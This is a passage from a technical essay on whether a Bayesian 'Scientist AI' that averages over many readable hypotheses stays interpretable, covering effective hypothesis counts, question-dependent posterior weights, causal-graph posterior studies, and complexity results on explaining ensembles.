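The plain count of 1,610 treats a hypothesis with a weight of 2 percent the same as one with 0.05 percent. The *effective number of hypotheses* is the number of equally weighted hypotheses that would be as spread out as the actual posterior. There are two common ways to calculate it, where $w_H$ is the weight of hypothesis $H$:

$$N_{\text{entropy}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_H w_H \ln w_H\Big) \approx 956 \qquad\qquad N_{\text{squares}} = \frac{1}{\sum_H w_H^2} \approx 227$$

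The entropy version measures how hard it is to identify a hypothesis picked at random according to the weights. This would take about ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions on average, roughly as many as with 956 equally weighted hypotheses. The version with squares measures how often two independent picks would match, which is about once in 227 tries.

The two numbers differ so much because squaring increases the relative influence of large weights. The ten leading hypotheses hold 20 percent of the weight but make up 91 percent of the sum of squares. The tail accounts for 89 percent of the entropy, so the entropy-based figure, 956, is more useful to someone worried about overlooking the tail. If all the weights were equal, both formulas would give the number of hypotheses.

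Both numbers also depend on how finely the system divides its theories. Suppose the 140 hypotheses that predict harm were minor variants of one theory, and someone merged them. The merged theory would have a weight of 7 percent and rank first. The effective number would fall from 956 to about 677 by entropy, and from 227 to about 108 by squares. But the system's answers would stay the same if the merged theory averaged its variants' predictions using their old weights. So a low rank can mean that a theory is implausible, or only that the system stores it in many versions.

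### Weights that depend on the question

In the formula for the mixture prediction, the question $x$ left the weights alone. This is correct when $x$ describes something people choose to do, such as giving a patient a drug, if the choice itself is no evidence for or against any theory. But a question can also take an event as given, and the hypotheses may differ on how likely that event was. The weights then have to change:

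$$P(H \mid x, D) \propto P(H \mid D)\,P(x \mid H, D)$$

This is the same rule that turned priors into posteriors, with $x$ as one more observation. Elkin and Pettigrew credit the version for pooled opinions to Howard Raiffa and illustrate it with two people at a racetrack. Daniel thinks a horse called Sugar very likely won yesterday, and Fang thinks she very likely didn't. When they learn that she won, Daniel's opinion should count for more in their joint forecast for today's race. If they began with equal weights, and Daniel had given Sugar an 80 percent chance of winning and Fang had given her 20 percent, their new weights are also 80 and 20 percent.

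Skipping this step can produce a badly wrong answer. In the drug example, suppose someone takes the second patient's chance of recovery under each hypothesis, given that the first patient has recovered, and averages those chances using the old weights. The result would be 50 percent instead of the correct 82 percent.

The same step can reorder the 1,610 hypotheses. Suppose the user asks how many people the action would hurt if it turned out to be harmful. The ten leading hypotheses ruled out harm, so their weight drops to zero, and the 140 share all the weight at about 0.7 percent each. If the user asks instead what would happen if the action proved safe, the 140 drop out and each leading hypothesis rises slightly to about 2.15 percent. A question can also assume that a particular theory is true, as Bengio and colleagues note, and then only that theory counts. Someone who had studied the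 ten leading hypotheses would therefore be prepared for some questions but know nothing useful about others.

### Each hypothesis's share of an answer

A defender of the design could reply that there is nothing mysterious in any of this. The mixture prediction is a sum, and the *share* of an answer that comes from each hypothesis is easy to calculate:

$$\text{share of } H = \frac{P(H \mid x, D)\,P(y \mid x, H, D)}{P(y \mid x, D)}$$

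In the rainy town, hypothesis A contributes 17 percentage points of the 24 percent chance of rain and B contributes 7, so their shares are about 71 and 29 percent. For the action that might cause harm, each of the 140 hypotheses has a share of about 0.7 percent, and every other hypothesis has a share of zero. Ranking by share therefore puts these 140 hypotheses at the top of the list, whereas they were hard to find in a ranking by weight.

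A hypothesis's share of an answer is also the weight it would have if that answer turned out to be true. Bengio's 2024 post proposes training a network to estimate this quantity for harm and using it to generate hypotheses under which an action is dangerous. If the estimates were accurate, every hypothesis generated for this action would be one of the 140. The user could read one and learn at least one way the action might go wrong.

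This is a good reply, and it covers the other examples too. For the two patients, listing the weights before and after the first recovery shows that $H_1$ rose from 50 to 90 percent, which fully explains why the second patient's chance went up. For the virus, the list shows half the weight on 10 days and half on 30. A system that can list its hypotheses and their weights can account exactly for every number it gives.

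But a complete account can still be hard to use. The list for the 7 percent has 140 entries with equal shares, so it gives no reason to read one before another. It also doesn't explain why the risk is 7 percent and not 70, because that depends on the 1,470 hypotheses under which the action is safe, which all have a share of zero. If the 140 hypotheses predict harm for a common reason, such as a chemical reaction that the others leave out, a person would have to find that reason by reading and comparing the hypotheses.

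## How many theories survive the data

In the cases that researchers have measured exactly, the number of hypotheses needed to make up most of the weight ranges from under a hundred to several billion. The number also depends on what counts as one theory. Probability theory gives some reason to expect the data to leave only three or four hypotheses with real weight. If that happened, a person could read all of them, and the remaining hypotheses would hardly matter.

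### Rivals and parts

*Rivals* are complete theories of which at most one can be right, such as "the virus first reached the island by ship" and "the virus first reached the island by plane". *Parts* belong to one larger theory and can all be true, such as "the virus spreads through the air" and "patients stay contagious for ten days". In their 2025 research plan, Bengio and colleagues expect a scientist AI to have many of both, with a large number of small mechanisms inside each theory and a posterior over whole theories.

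PoE-World, a system that learns to predict Atari video games, is made entirely of parts. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, have a language model write hundreds of small Python programs, each covering one regularity of the game. In Montezuma's Revenge, one program might say that a player who touches a skull dies, and another that pressing "left" on a platform moves the player left. The system predicts the next moment of the game, $o$, by multiplying the programs' probabilities:

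$$P(o) \propto \prod_i p_i(o)^{\theta_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability under program $i$, and $\theta_i$ is a weight the system fits to recorded play. A program that doesn't cover a feature of the game gives all values of that feature the same probability, so it drops out of the product.

Suppose the skull program gives a 90 percent chance that the player dies, and the platform program, which doesn't cover death, gives 50 percent by default. With both weights set to 1, multiplying the predictions gives $0.9 \times 0.5$ for death and $0.1 \times 0.5$ for survival, which rescales to a 90 percent chance of death. Averaging the two programs as equally weighted rivals would give 70 percent.

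The weights in PoE-World also mean something different from posterior weights. Any number of programs can have a large $\theta_i$ at once, whereas posterior weights must add up to 1, so one theory can gain weight only if others lose it.

A person who wants to know what skulls do in PoE-World can read the skull program and skip the ones about ladders. Without the skull program, the model would no longer predict that skulls kill. To understand a model built from parts like these, a person needs to know what each part does and how the parts interact. Deleting one of 100 equally weighted rival theories, by contrast, changes no probability by more than one percentage point. To understand the rivals, a person needs to know where they disagree and how much weight each side has.

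Piriyakulkij and colleagues report that their PoE-World model of Montezuma's Revenge has more than 4,000 lines of code. WorldCoder, an earlier system that writes a single program, produced fewer than 100 lines for the same game. The shorter program is much easier to read, but it lets the player fly around the map. It predicted the next observation correctly in 10 percent of random test frames, compared with 31 percent for PoE-World. The PoE-World model is long, but it is still only one theory, and a programmer can read it a piece at a time.

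There can be far more complete theories than pieces a person has to read, because disagreements about separate parts multiply. If a theory has 20 parts and each part has two plausible versions, there are $2^{20}$, or about a million, complete theories. If all the versions are equally plausible and the choices are independent, each complete theory has about a millionth of the weight, but a person only has to read 40 short pieces. In the 2026 version of Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues define the posterior over ways of marking a vast set of statements true or false, and thirty unsettled statements are enough for more than a billion complete combinations. If the choices depend on one another, the saving is smaller because a person also has to learn which versions go together.

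### Why the data should leave few theories

In his 2024 post, Bengio writes that the set of plausible hypotheses tends to shrink as data come in, "exponentially, in general". The reason is that likelihoods multiply. Bengio and colleagues give the rate in their 2024 paper on preventing harm. If $H^*$ is the true theory and $H$ a rival, each observation $z$ raises the logarithm of the ratio of their weights, on average, by

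$$D(H^* \,\|\, H) = \sum_z P(z \mid H^*) \ln \frac{P(z \mid H^*)}{P(z \mid H)}$$

This quantity, the *relative entropy*, measures how far the rival's predictions are from the truth. In the rainy town, suppose hypothesis A is true and it rains on a third of days. B predicts rain on one day in seven, so its relative entropy is about 0.115, and the odds in favor of A typically grow by about 12 percent a day. If the odds started even, they would be about 31 to 1 after a month and nearly 100,000 to 1 after 100 days.

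Bengio and colleagues prove that the true theory's weight approaches 100 percent as observations accumulate, and that after some point it always ranks first. Like their result about harm, the proof assumes that observations are independent and that the true theory is in the set. It also assumes that no two theories give the same probabilities to all observations. The proof doesn't give a general limit on how many observations this takes, because the number depends on how close the rival theories' predictions are to the true theory's.

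Suppose a third hypothesis in the rainy town puts the daily chance of rain at 34 percent instead of one third. Its relative entropy is about 0.0001, so it would take about 46,000 days, or 126 years, for the odds against it to reach 100 to 1. The delay hardly matters for forecasting rain, since the two forecasts differ by less than a percentage point. The worrying rivals are theories that agree on everything anyone has observed but disagree about something nobody has tried, because the data give no reason to drop either.

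Bengio cautions that the set of hypotheses starts out infinite, so even after shrinking exponentially it may be too large for a computer to handle.

### Counting causal graphs

Causal graphs are a good test case because computers can exactly sum the posterior weight of every possible graph for up to about 20 variables, even though just ten variables allow about $10^{18}$ graphs.

According to *Being Bayesian About Network Structure* (Friedman and Koller, 2003), the posterior has a sharp peak at one graph when data are plentiful for the size of the model. But a biologist may have only a few hundred experiments on thousands of genes, each a variable in the model. Many different graphs, possibly exponentially many, then explain the data reasonably well, so picking one is somewhat arbitrary.

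Tian, He and Ram (2012), in *Bayesian Model Averaging Using the k-best Bayesian Network Structures*, measured what share of the total weight the most probable graphs hold. They found these graphs for several standard data sets and for samples from an artificial network, then divided the graphs' combined weight by the exact total.

| Data set | Variables | Cases | Best graphs counted | Share of all posterior weight |
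|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursery | 9 | 12,960 | 100 | 100% (rounded) |
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 10 | 958 | 1,000 | 76% |
| Letter | 17 | 20,000 | 100 | 16% |
| Zoo | 17 | 101 | 100 | 0.000001% |
| Artificial network | 15 | 200 | 100 | 0.0013% |
| Artificial network | 15 | 5,000 | 100 | 0.0003% |

Nursery has few variables and many cases, and its posterior is highly concentrated. Zoo has many variables but few cases, and its posterior is spread over at least 7.6 billion graphs, because even the best graph has a weight of only about $1.3 \times 10^{-10}$.

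The result for the artificial network is more surprising. When the data grew from 200 cases to 5,000, the top 100 graphs' share of the total weight fell. The data did separate these graphs from one another. The best was only 1.7 times as probable as the hundredth with 200 cases, and about 2,400 times as probable with 5,000. But nearly all the weight still belonged to graphs outside the top 100. Each of those was at most as probable as the hundredth, so there must be at least nine billion of them.

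Tian and colleagues also mention a rule by David Madigan and Adrian Raftery, which discards any model that is more than 20 times less probable than the best one. Under this rule, between 10 and 100 graphs survive in the 5,000-case posterior, compared with more than nine billion in the group that holds most of the weight. The smaller count suits a user who wants to know which theories do best individually, but a mixture prediction uses all nine billion.

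The tail may matter less than its size suggests. Tian and colleagues also tested how well the graphs recovered the true connections in the artificial network. With 5,000 cases, the top 100 graphs did almost as well as the full average, despite holding 0.0003 percent of the weight. Most of the billions of other graphs presumably share the main connections with the top 100 and differ in minor ones. This result is reassuring for questions about strong, common features, but it provides little evidence about a rare harm that only some graphs in the tail predict.

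These counts may also overstate the problem for a scientist AI, because Tian and colleagues gave every graph the same prior. With 15 variables there are 210 possible arrows, and naming one takes nearly 8 bits. A prior based on length would therefore make a graph roughly 200 times less probable for each additional arrow, which should shrink the tail considerably. However, it would not favor one graph over another of the same length, and a theory about medicine or the economy would have far more than 17 variables.

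There is also little evidence from larger problems. In the 2025 plan, Bengio and colleagues cite work by Tristan Deleu and others in which neural networks generate each causal model with roughly its posterior probability. They add that researchers have tried this only on theories in particular domains, short enough for a network much smaller than those of leading AI systems, and have yet to show how the methods scale.

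### Why some rivals never drop out

More data can't separate theories that give the same probabilities to everything anyone observes, such as the two models of sleep and mood. In the counts by Tian and colleagues, two graphs tied for first place on Nursery, 12 on Letter and 76 on Tic-Tac-Toe, mostly because no passive observation could tell the tied graphs apart. (Some of the Tic-Tac-Toe graphs connect different variables and still tie, perhaps because the board is symmetrical.) If ten variables are all directly connected to each other, the arrows can follow any of $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ orderings and fit the observations equally well. However much data of the same kind arrives, the ratio of such graphs' probabilities stays equal to the ratio of their priors.

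Counting each group of indistinguishable graphs as one theory would not always leave a short list. *Partial Order MCMC for Structure Discovery in Bayesian Networks* (2012) notes that even a whole group often has a very small posterior probability.

A theory written in ordinary language can also appear many times in different words. Suppose a theory has 20 statements, each with two equally short wordings. It can then appear in the posterior about a million times, with identical predictions each time. Anyone who recognizes the copies has only one theory to understand, but the copies distort the weights. A rival with ten such statements has only 1,024 versions, so the longer theory gets 1,024 times as many entries, which cancels 10 bits of the penalty for its length. The statistician Edward George proposed *dilution priors* for this situation. They give a group of near-duplicates a roughly fixed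 total weight, however many copies it contains. To use such a prior, a scientist AI would need some way to recognize that two differently worded theories mean the same thing.

Approximate theories can also stay in use side by side, as chemical approximations do with quantum physics. Bengio and colleagues point out in the 2025 plan that a system with limited computing power will misjudge what quantum physics predicts for large molecules, so it will underestimate how well the theory fits the data and give it too little weight. The chemical approximations, which require less computation, then receive more weight, as do biological concepts for even larger systems. More computing power might remove some of these theories, but more observations would not.

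Physics and chemistry don't fit neatly into either of the categories above. Both can be right within their limits, so they aren't rivals, and chemistry covers molecules that physics already covers, so it isn't an extra part. If a system gave a chemical approximation 95 percent of the weight and quantum physics 5 percent, a user might think the evidence had turned against quantum physics, when the weights would only reflect how much computation each one takes.

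A posterior can also concentrate on a single wrong theory. Bengio and colleagues write in their 2024 paper that if the true theory is missing from the set, the weight gathers on whichever theories are closest to it in relative entropy. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only two theories in the set put its chance of heads at 60 percent and 40 percent. Both are equally wrong. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of the 60 percent theory by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, a difference of 100 between the numbers of heads and tails is not unusual and would produce odds of $1.5^{100}$, or about $4 \times 10^{17}$, to 1. The system would be practically certain of one of the two theories, and chance would decide which. A user who saw nearly all the weight on one theory could easily mistake it for the true one.

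### Systems that keep readable theories

Several recent systems produce theories that people can read, though not all of them weigh the theories against one another. Theorizer, from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, generates theories from research papers. In *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale*, Jansen, Clark and colleagues (2026) gave it 100 questions about AI research. They asked for either accurate or novel theories, with and without access to the literature. Theorizer produced 2,856 theories, about seven per question in each of the four conditions, drawing on 13,744 papers. Most consist of one or two laws, each with its scope and supporting evidence.

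Jansen and colleagues evaluate each law separately. On average, the language model itself gives a law a 67 to 83 percent chance of being true, depending on the condition. Posterior weights over rival theories would have to sum to 100 percent, so these estimates can't be posterior weights. Two of Theorizer's laws can both be true, so its output is closer to a list of separate findings than to a posterior.

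Theorizer's results also show how slowly evidence arrives for new ideas. Jansen and colleagues checked its laws against papers from the following six months. Of the laws it wrote from the literature with accuracy as the goal, 51 percent were tested by at least one paper, and on average about 90 percent of the evidence was favorable. When the goal was novelty, 16 percent had a relevant paper, and without access to the literature 4 percent did. The other novel laws survived that half year because no paper tested them. A scientist AI that proposes original theories would probably face the same shortage of evidence, however much data it had on other subjects.

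*A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (Wahl, Schenk and colleagues, 2026) treats the search for a scientific model as sampling from a distribution over all the models that could explain the data. A language model proposes and revises candidate models, and the paper's system, ModelSMC, weights them by likelihood-based criteria.

Of these systems, the one in *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) is the most like a small Bayesian scientist. A language model proposes formulas or equations, and ordinary numerical software fits them to the data and weights them using an approximate form of Bayes' rule. The agent then chooses the experiment whose outcome the candidates disagree about most. Such an experiment is the direct way to separate rival candidates that passive observation can't, but Scientist AI would have to rely on people to run it.

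The agent keeps few enough models in each domain that a specialist could read them all. For chemical reactions, it starts with nine textbook mechanisms and up to 12 proposals, and keeps between 6 and 24 at a time. It keeps at most 14 models for simulated diabetes patients and starts with four for simulated neurons. It averages the models' predictions for patients and neurons, but uses only the best formula to predict chemical reactions.

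The data may have left more than 24 plausible formulas. Murphy limits the collection partly to save computing time, and he warns that pruning can discard a model that would have become useful later. He judges the agent by its predictions rather than by whether it finds the true mechanism, because different mechanisms can predict similar results. In one chemical example, the true law was a simple power of the concentration. After 15 measurements, the agent preferred a formula that levels off at high concentrations, and its prediction error was more than twice the passing limit.

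The agent also reserves no weight for theories that nobody has proposed yet, so the weights in the collection always add up to 100 percent, even if every model in it is poor. To catch this, the agent checks its predictions against the measurements and prompts the language model for new candidates when the error is too large. In Murphy's example of one reaction, six inadequate laws shared all the weight until three new laws replaced three of them after 15 measurements. The error fell sharply when the agent switched to one of the new laws.

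## Whether readable parts make a readable whole

An optimist about Scientist AI would say that a specialist who has read all the models in a small collection like Murphy's can understand their average too, and that with more patience the same is true of thousands of hypotheses. The argument has three premises:

1. Each hypothesis is readable.
2. The mixture adds only one weight per hypothesis and a sum.
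3. Anyone who can read the parts and the rule that combines them can read the whole.

It follows that people can read the mixture. Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher who has written with Bengio, takes a similar view in an online comment, saying that a large ensemble of simple heuristics is arguably fine as long as people can understand the heuristics themselves.

The argument uses "read" in two senses. Each hypothesis only has to be readable on its own, but the whole has to be surveyable, meaning that a person can take it in together, or users won't know why the AI gave a particular answer. The third premise therefore has to establish that readable hypotheses make a surveyable whole.

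### The parts and the weights

Even Skalse doubts that the first premise holds everywhere. He expects that in some domains a system can match its competitors' performance only if it includes a few components that nobody can interpret.

A model can also be hard to explain even when all of it can be inspected. In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) study decision trees, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions, and collections of if-then rules. They prove that some kinds of explanation are hard to compute even for a single such model, and that rule collections can be harder to explain than trees. In an ordered list, for example, rule 30 takes effect only when none of the 29 rules above it applies, so a person can't tell what it does by reading it alone. A hypothesis made of many readable rules can therefore be hard to understand as a whole, even before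 the AI averages it with others.

The second premise is correct about the formula, as long as the question doesn't change the weights. It is less clear that the weights are easy to understand. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) argues that even people without statistical training easily understand models' posterior probabilities. But it warns that a probability close to one means only that a model seems less useless than the others.

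Near-duplicates can also make the weights misleading. *Quantifying the Quark Gluon Plasma* (2021) gives the example of ten models, nine of them nearly identical. If all ten have equal weight, a reader would see ten equal alternatives, although there are only two ideas, one with 90 percent of the weight.

Better weights and shorter hypotheses could reduce these difficulties, but the third premise would remain doubtful even if the first two were true.

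### What carries over from the parts

Whether a whole shares a property of its parts depends on the property and on how the parts combine. A mosaic made of glass tiles is glass, but it can have many colors even if each tile has only one. Inferring that the mosaic is a single color because each tile is would commit the *fallacy of composition*.

Some properties shared by every hypothesis must also hold for a mixture with fixed weights. If every hypothesis puts the risk of harm below 2 percent, so does the mixture, because an average of numbers below 2 is below 2. If every hypothesis predicts that doubling a dose would raise the risk, the mixture predicts it too. A computer could check such properties one hypothesis at a time, so nobody would need to understand the whole collection.

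Other properties of the hypotheses don't carry over to the mixture. The outcomes for the two patients in the drug trial were independent under each hypothesis but not under the mixture. The shape of a prediction can also change. Suppose that under each of 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses, a drug's risk jumps from 5 to 60 percent above a critical dose, and that these critical doses are evenly spaced between 0 and 100 milligrams. The mixture has 1,000 steps of 0.055 percentage points each, so the risk seems to climb steadily with the dose.

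The whole is easier to describe than the parts here, since one sentence covers it, but that sentence is false under every theory in the collection. A doctor who relied on it might expect a slightly higher dose to be only slightly more dangerous, when under every theory a small increase could make the dose much more dangerous.

The third premise also seems too strong, because it implies that large neural networks are readable, which is plainly untrue. Each unit in a typical network multiplies some numbers by weights, adds them up, and passes the total on if it is positive. Anyone can learn this rule, and how the units connect, in an afternoon. By the third premise, that would be enough to read the whole network.

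An optimist can fairly reply that a unit in a network isn't readable, because it doesn't express a claim about the world. A better test would use parts that a person can read, such as short rules and small decision trees. Computer scientists have studied ensembles of these in detail.

### How hard it is to explain an ensemble

An *ensemble* is a group of models that produce one answer together. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) compare how much computation it takes to explain an ensemble's answer with how much it takes to explain a single member's. They consider ensembles of decision trees, linear models (which add up points for each feature and compare the total with a threshold) and neural networks. The members vote, with equal or unequal weights.

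A small example can illustrate the five tasks they study. Suppose three models each check a patient for one feature: being over 60, smoking, or high blood pressure. A model votes "high risk" if the patient has its feature, and the majority decides. One patient has all three features.

- *Checking a sufficient reason* means deciding whether certain features settle the result, whatever the others are. Age and smoking do, because they supply two of the three votes.
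- *Finding the smallest sufficient reason* means finding the fewest features that settle the result, which is two here.
- *Finding the smallest change* means finding the fewest features that would have to differ to reverse the result. This is also two.
- *Counting completions* means fixing some features and calculating how often the result stays the same as the others vary. If only age is fixed, it stays the same in three of four cases.
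- *Computing Shapley values* means dividing the credit for a result among the features, by averaging what each one adds over every order in which they could be revealed. If half of all patients have each feature, independently, then half are high risk. This patient's result is 0.5 above that average, and each feature gets a third of the difference, or about 0.17.

With three yes-or-no features there are only eight kinds of patient, so a person can do all of this by hand. With 100 features there are about $10^{30}$, and the question is whether a computer can find a shortcut.

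In the table below, "easy" means that computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. No known method solves NP-complete or coNP-complete tasks that fast, and most computer scientists believe none exists. They believe $\Sigma_2^P$-complete tasks are harder still, and the counting problems labeled #P are even harder than those.

| Task | One tree | Ensemble of trees | One linear model | Ensemble of linear models |
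|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason | easy | coNP-complete | easy | coNP-complete |
| Find the smallest change | easy | NP-complete | easy | NP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | easy | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
| Count completions | easy | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| Compute Shapley values | easy | #P-hard | #P-complete | #P-hard |

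The proofs use yes-or-no features and results, and the Shapley values assume that features are independent. Under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP, a single tree is strictly easier to explain than an ensemble of trees on all five tasks. A single linear model is strictly easier than an ensemble on the first three, and on the other two as well if its weights are small whole numbers. Neural networks show no such gap, because even a single one is hard to explain and a computer can quickly rewrite several networks and their vote as one larger network.

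Making the members smaller doesn't help. Suppose an ensemble has $n$ short rules, each of which votes yes only if a few conditions all hold, and $n-1$ members that always vote yes. A majority of the $2n-1$ members is $n$, so the ensemble outputs yes exactly when at least one rule applies. It can output no only if there is a case where none of the rules apply. Deciding whether such a case exists is a version of the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete even when each rule has only three conditions. So even though each member fits on one line and the ensemble only takes a majority vote, there is no known efficient way to tell in general whether it ever outputs no.

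Using fewer members helps when the members are trees. Every case ends at one leaf (an endpoint) of each tree, so $k$ trees with $m$ leaves each allow at most $m^k$ combinations, which a computer can check one by one if there are few enough. With eight leaves per tree, three trees allow up to 512 combinations, ten allow about a billion, and 100 allow about $10^{90}$. Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are easier to explain than many shallow ones, at least for four of the tasks. But finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard even for one tree.

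Two linear models that a person could read in a minute can be hard to analyze once they are combined. Suppose one votes yes if a patient's points total more than 1,000, the other votes yes if the same points total less than 1,000, and the combined result is yes if either model votes yes. The result is no only for a patient whose points total exactly 1,000. Deciding whether any combination of points adds up to that total is the subset-sum problem, which is also NP-complete.

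### What worst-case hardness leaves open

These theorems show that no efficient method works for every ensemble, unless standard beliefs about computation are wrong. A particular ensemble may still be easy. Subset-sum, for instance, is hard only when the numbers can be very large, so a computer could easily handle two scorecards that award one or two points per feature. Bassan and colleagues mention that researchers already use general-purpose logic solvers to explain tree ensembles.

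Approximate answers are often easy too. A computer can estimate a completion count by trying 10,000 random cases, which usually gives the percentage to within one point. But that sample would probably miss a combination of features that reverses the result once in a million cases, and a safety check may need to find that combination.

Computing time is also different from human understanding, as Bassan and colleagues acknowledge. By their measure, a single tree with a million leaves is easy to explain on most tasks, although no person could take it all in. But a doctor may be satisfied with an explanation that mentions five features, even if a computer would need years to prove that four are enough.

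A posterior averages its theories' predictions rather than taking a vote. The hardness results still apply if a guardrail rejects an action whenever the average probability of harm passes a threshold, because Bassan and colleagues extend them to ensembles that average probabilities and then apply a cutoff. If the user wants only the average itself, at least one task, computing Shapley values, becomes much easier. The Shapley values of an average are the averages of the members' Shapley values, so a computer could calculate them for a mixture of 10,000 small trees in about 10,000 times the time it needs for one.

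*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, 2025) finds a similar contrast for models that add up separate functions of the features. Many researchers consider these models interpretable. How hard they are to explain depends partly on whether the output is a number or a category, and partly on what kinds of input they accept.

The theorems also concern explanations in terms of features, whereas a mixture can be explained in terms of its hypotheses, and each hypothesis's share of an answer is easy to calculate. So the theorems don't refute the optimist, but they do show that the third premise isn't always true. People, or even computers, may be able to read every part and the combining rule and still have no feasible way to answer a simple question about the whole.

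### A readable list and an unreadable average

Bayesian rule lists allow a direct comparison between one readable hypothesis and an average of many. In *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015) used them to predict strokes in patients with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Each hypothesis is a list of if-then rules, and the prior favors lists with few rules and few conditions per rule, much as Scientist AI's prior favors short theories.

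One list of rules, built from the records of 12,586 patients, estimates a patient's risk of having a stroke within a year of diagnosis. Of the patients in those records, 14 percent had a stroke in that time. The first rule gives a 59 percent risk to patients over 60 who are paralyzed on one side of the body. The next gives 48 percent to any remaining patient with a cerebrovascular disorder, and the third gives 24 percent to anyone still remaining who has had a mini-stroke. The list has only seven lines, so a doctor can find a patient's risk in seconds and see the reason for it.

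Letham and colleagues compared single lists like this one with the average over the whole posterior. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had a stroke above a random patient who didn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Method | All patients | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single rule list | 0.756 | 0.747 | 0.738 |
| Average over the posterior | 0.775 | 0.765 | 0.778 |
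| Random forest | 0.774 | 0.764 | 0.773 |
| CHADS₂, a score doctors use | 0.721 | 0.717 | 0.730 |

The average did about as well as a random forest, a large ensemble of decision trees that many people treat as a black box. The single list scored about two points out of 100 lower than the average, or four points lower among men, but it still did better than the score in clinical use.

Letham and colleagues write that a classifier that uses the entire posterior is "no longer interpretable". They did not test this on readers, but their judgment deserves some weight because they designed every part of the system to be readable. The classifier averages over tens of thousands of sampled lists, many of them repeated or nearly identical. Lists from different portions of the data also shared many conditions, so a doctor who had studied one list would probably recognize much of what the average relied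 on.

Letham and colleagues chose a single list that was the most probable among those of roughly average length and complexity, rather than the most probable overall, which may be much shorter than a typical list. A doctor who reads the chosen list sees a good representative of the posterior, but most of the weight may be on other lists.

Later researchers tried to make the average readable while keeping its accuracy. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Model Interpretability in Bayesian Framework* (2019) uses an unrestricted Bayesian model for prediction, then fits a small tree as a surrogate. Its trees were more accurate than those from an earlier approach that builds the preference for simplicity into the prior. But a surrogate only approximates the original model, so other researchers asked what an exact copy would look like.

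### One tree that replaces a forest

In 1996, Leo Breiman and Nong Shang proposed replacing an ensemble of trees with a single "born-again" tree of similar accuracy. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020), Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer looked for the smallest single tree that gives the same answer as the ensemble for every possible input.

This problem is NP-hard, and so is checking that a proposed tree matches the forest. The single tree may need to be as deep as the sum of the original trees' depths. For ten trees of depth three, that means up to 30 questions in a row, and a full tree of that depth has about a billion leaves.

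In practice, Vidal and colleagues found optimal trees for forests of ten trees on six data sets. They minimized either the number of questions on the longest path or the number of leaves:

| Data set | Leaves in the whole forest | Exact tree with least depth | Exact tree with fewest leaves | Least-depth tree after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61 | 2,279 | 890 | 36 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 47 | 120 | 37 | 31 |
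| FICO (credit) | 47 | 71 | 39 | 16 |
| HTRU2 (pulsars) | 43 | 20 | 12 | 13 |
| Pima (diabetes) | 54 | 460 | 170 | 79 |
| Seeds | 56 | 451 | 215 | 22 |
| Average | 51 | 567 | 227 | 33 |

On average, the shallowest single tree that exactly reproduces the forest's majority vote has 11 times as many leaves as the forest. For breast cancer, even the single tree with the fewest leaves has nearly 15 times as many. A person could read the forest's ten small trees in a few minutes, but spelling out the distinctions they jointly make takes hundreds of separate cases. A single tree that also reproduced the exact share of votes would need at least as many leaves.

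But the results vary widely. For COMPAS, FICO and HTRU2, the smallest exact tree has fewer leaves than the forest, so by that measure the whole is simpler than its parts combined. A person may also have less work following a single prediction, because the least-depth trees require about nine questions on the longest path, while a forest of ten trees can require 30.

The optimist's best evidence is in the last column. Vidal and colleagues removed every split with no training examples on one side, which shrank the average tree from 567 leaves to 33. Average accuracy on new data fell only from 80.4 to 80.3 percent. Nearly all the complexity had come from combinations of features absent from the training data, some of them impossible, such as a pregnant man.

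A short account of the average may therefore predict ordinary cases almost as well as the full average does. This is less reassuring for a safety system, because people will ask a scientist AI about new drugs and untried plans, and some of these will fall in the regions that the pruning simplified.

### A dispute about what the posterior adds

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, describes a family of approaches to building AI with quantitative safety guarantees. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, a skeptical commenter wrote that the Bayesian part of Bengio's agenda adds little. The commenter was enthusiastic about finding any interpretable hypothesis that does well on hard prediction tasks, and thought that "all the action was in making interpretable predictors".

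Skalse replied, much as Bengio argues, that keeping several explanations matters when a system encounters unfamiliar situations. He gave the example of a network that was supposed to distinguish types of tanks but learned to distinguish night from day. A system that tracked all the plausible patterns would have some chance of detecting when they disagreed in a new situation.

The commenter doubted that a posterior would do this any better than a handful of separately trained networks. If the prior resembles that of ordinary networks, most of the hypotheses in the posterior will have learned the same false pattern. Skalse agreed that in the limit such a posterior would act much like a large ensemble of networks. He listed four possible advantages of an explicitly Bayesian method:

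- It might approximate the posterior with far less computation than a huge ensemble.
- It might be easier to prove guarantees about.
- It might handle questions about very improbable events better.
- It might have a prior that people can interpret or change more easily.

He added that these would remain speculation until there was a concrete algorithm to analyze. The commenter thought only the last would be useful, and saw no need for Bayesian methods to get it.

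The commenter seems right that averaging doesn't make hypotheses readable. Their readability has to come from the prior, the language and the training. But the value of keeping rival explanations doesn't depend on how readable they are. In the example of sleep and mood, a single readable theory could lead to a confident but wrong prediction about the sleeping pill, and a reader might still find the theory entirely convincing.

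Neither side asked whether people could understand the combined predictor, and both seem to take the third premise for granted. The commenter wrote that an ensemble of interpretable predictors as capable as the best models would be very useful, and Skalse's remark about heuristics suggests a similar view.

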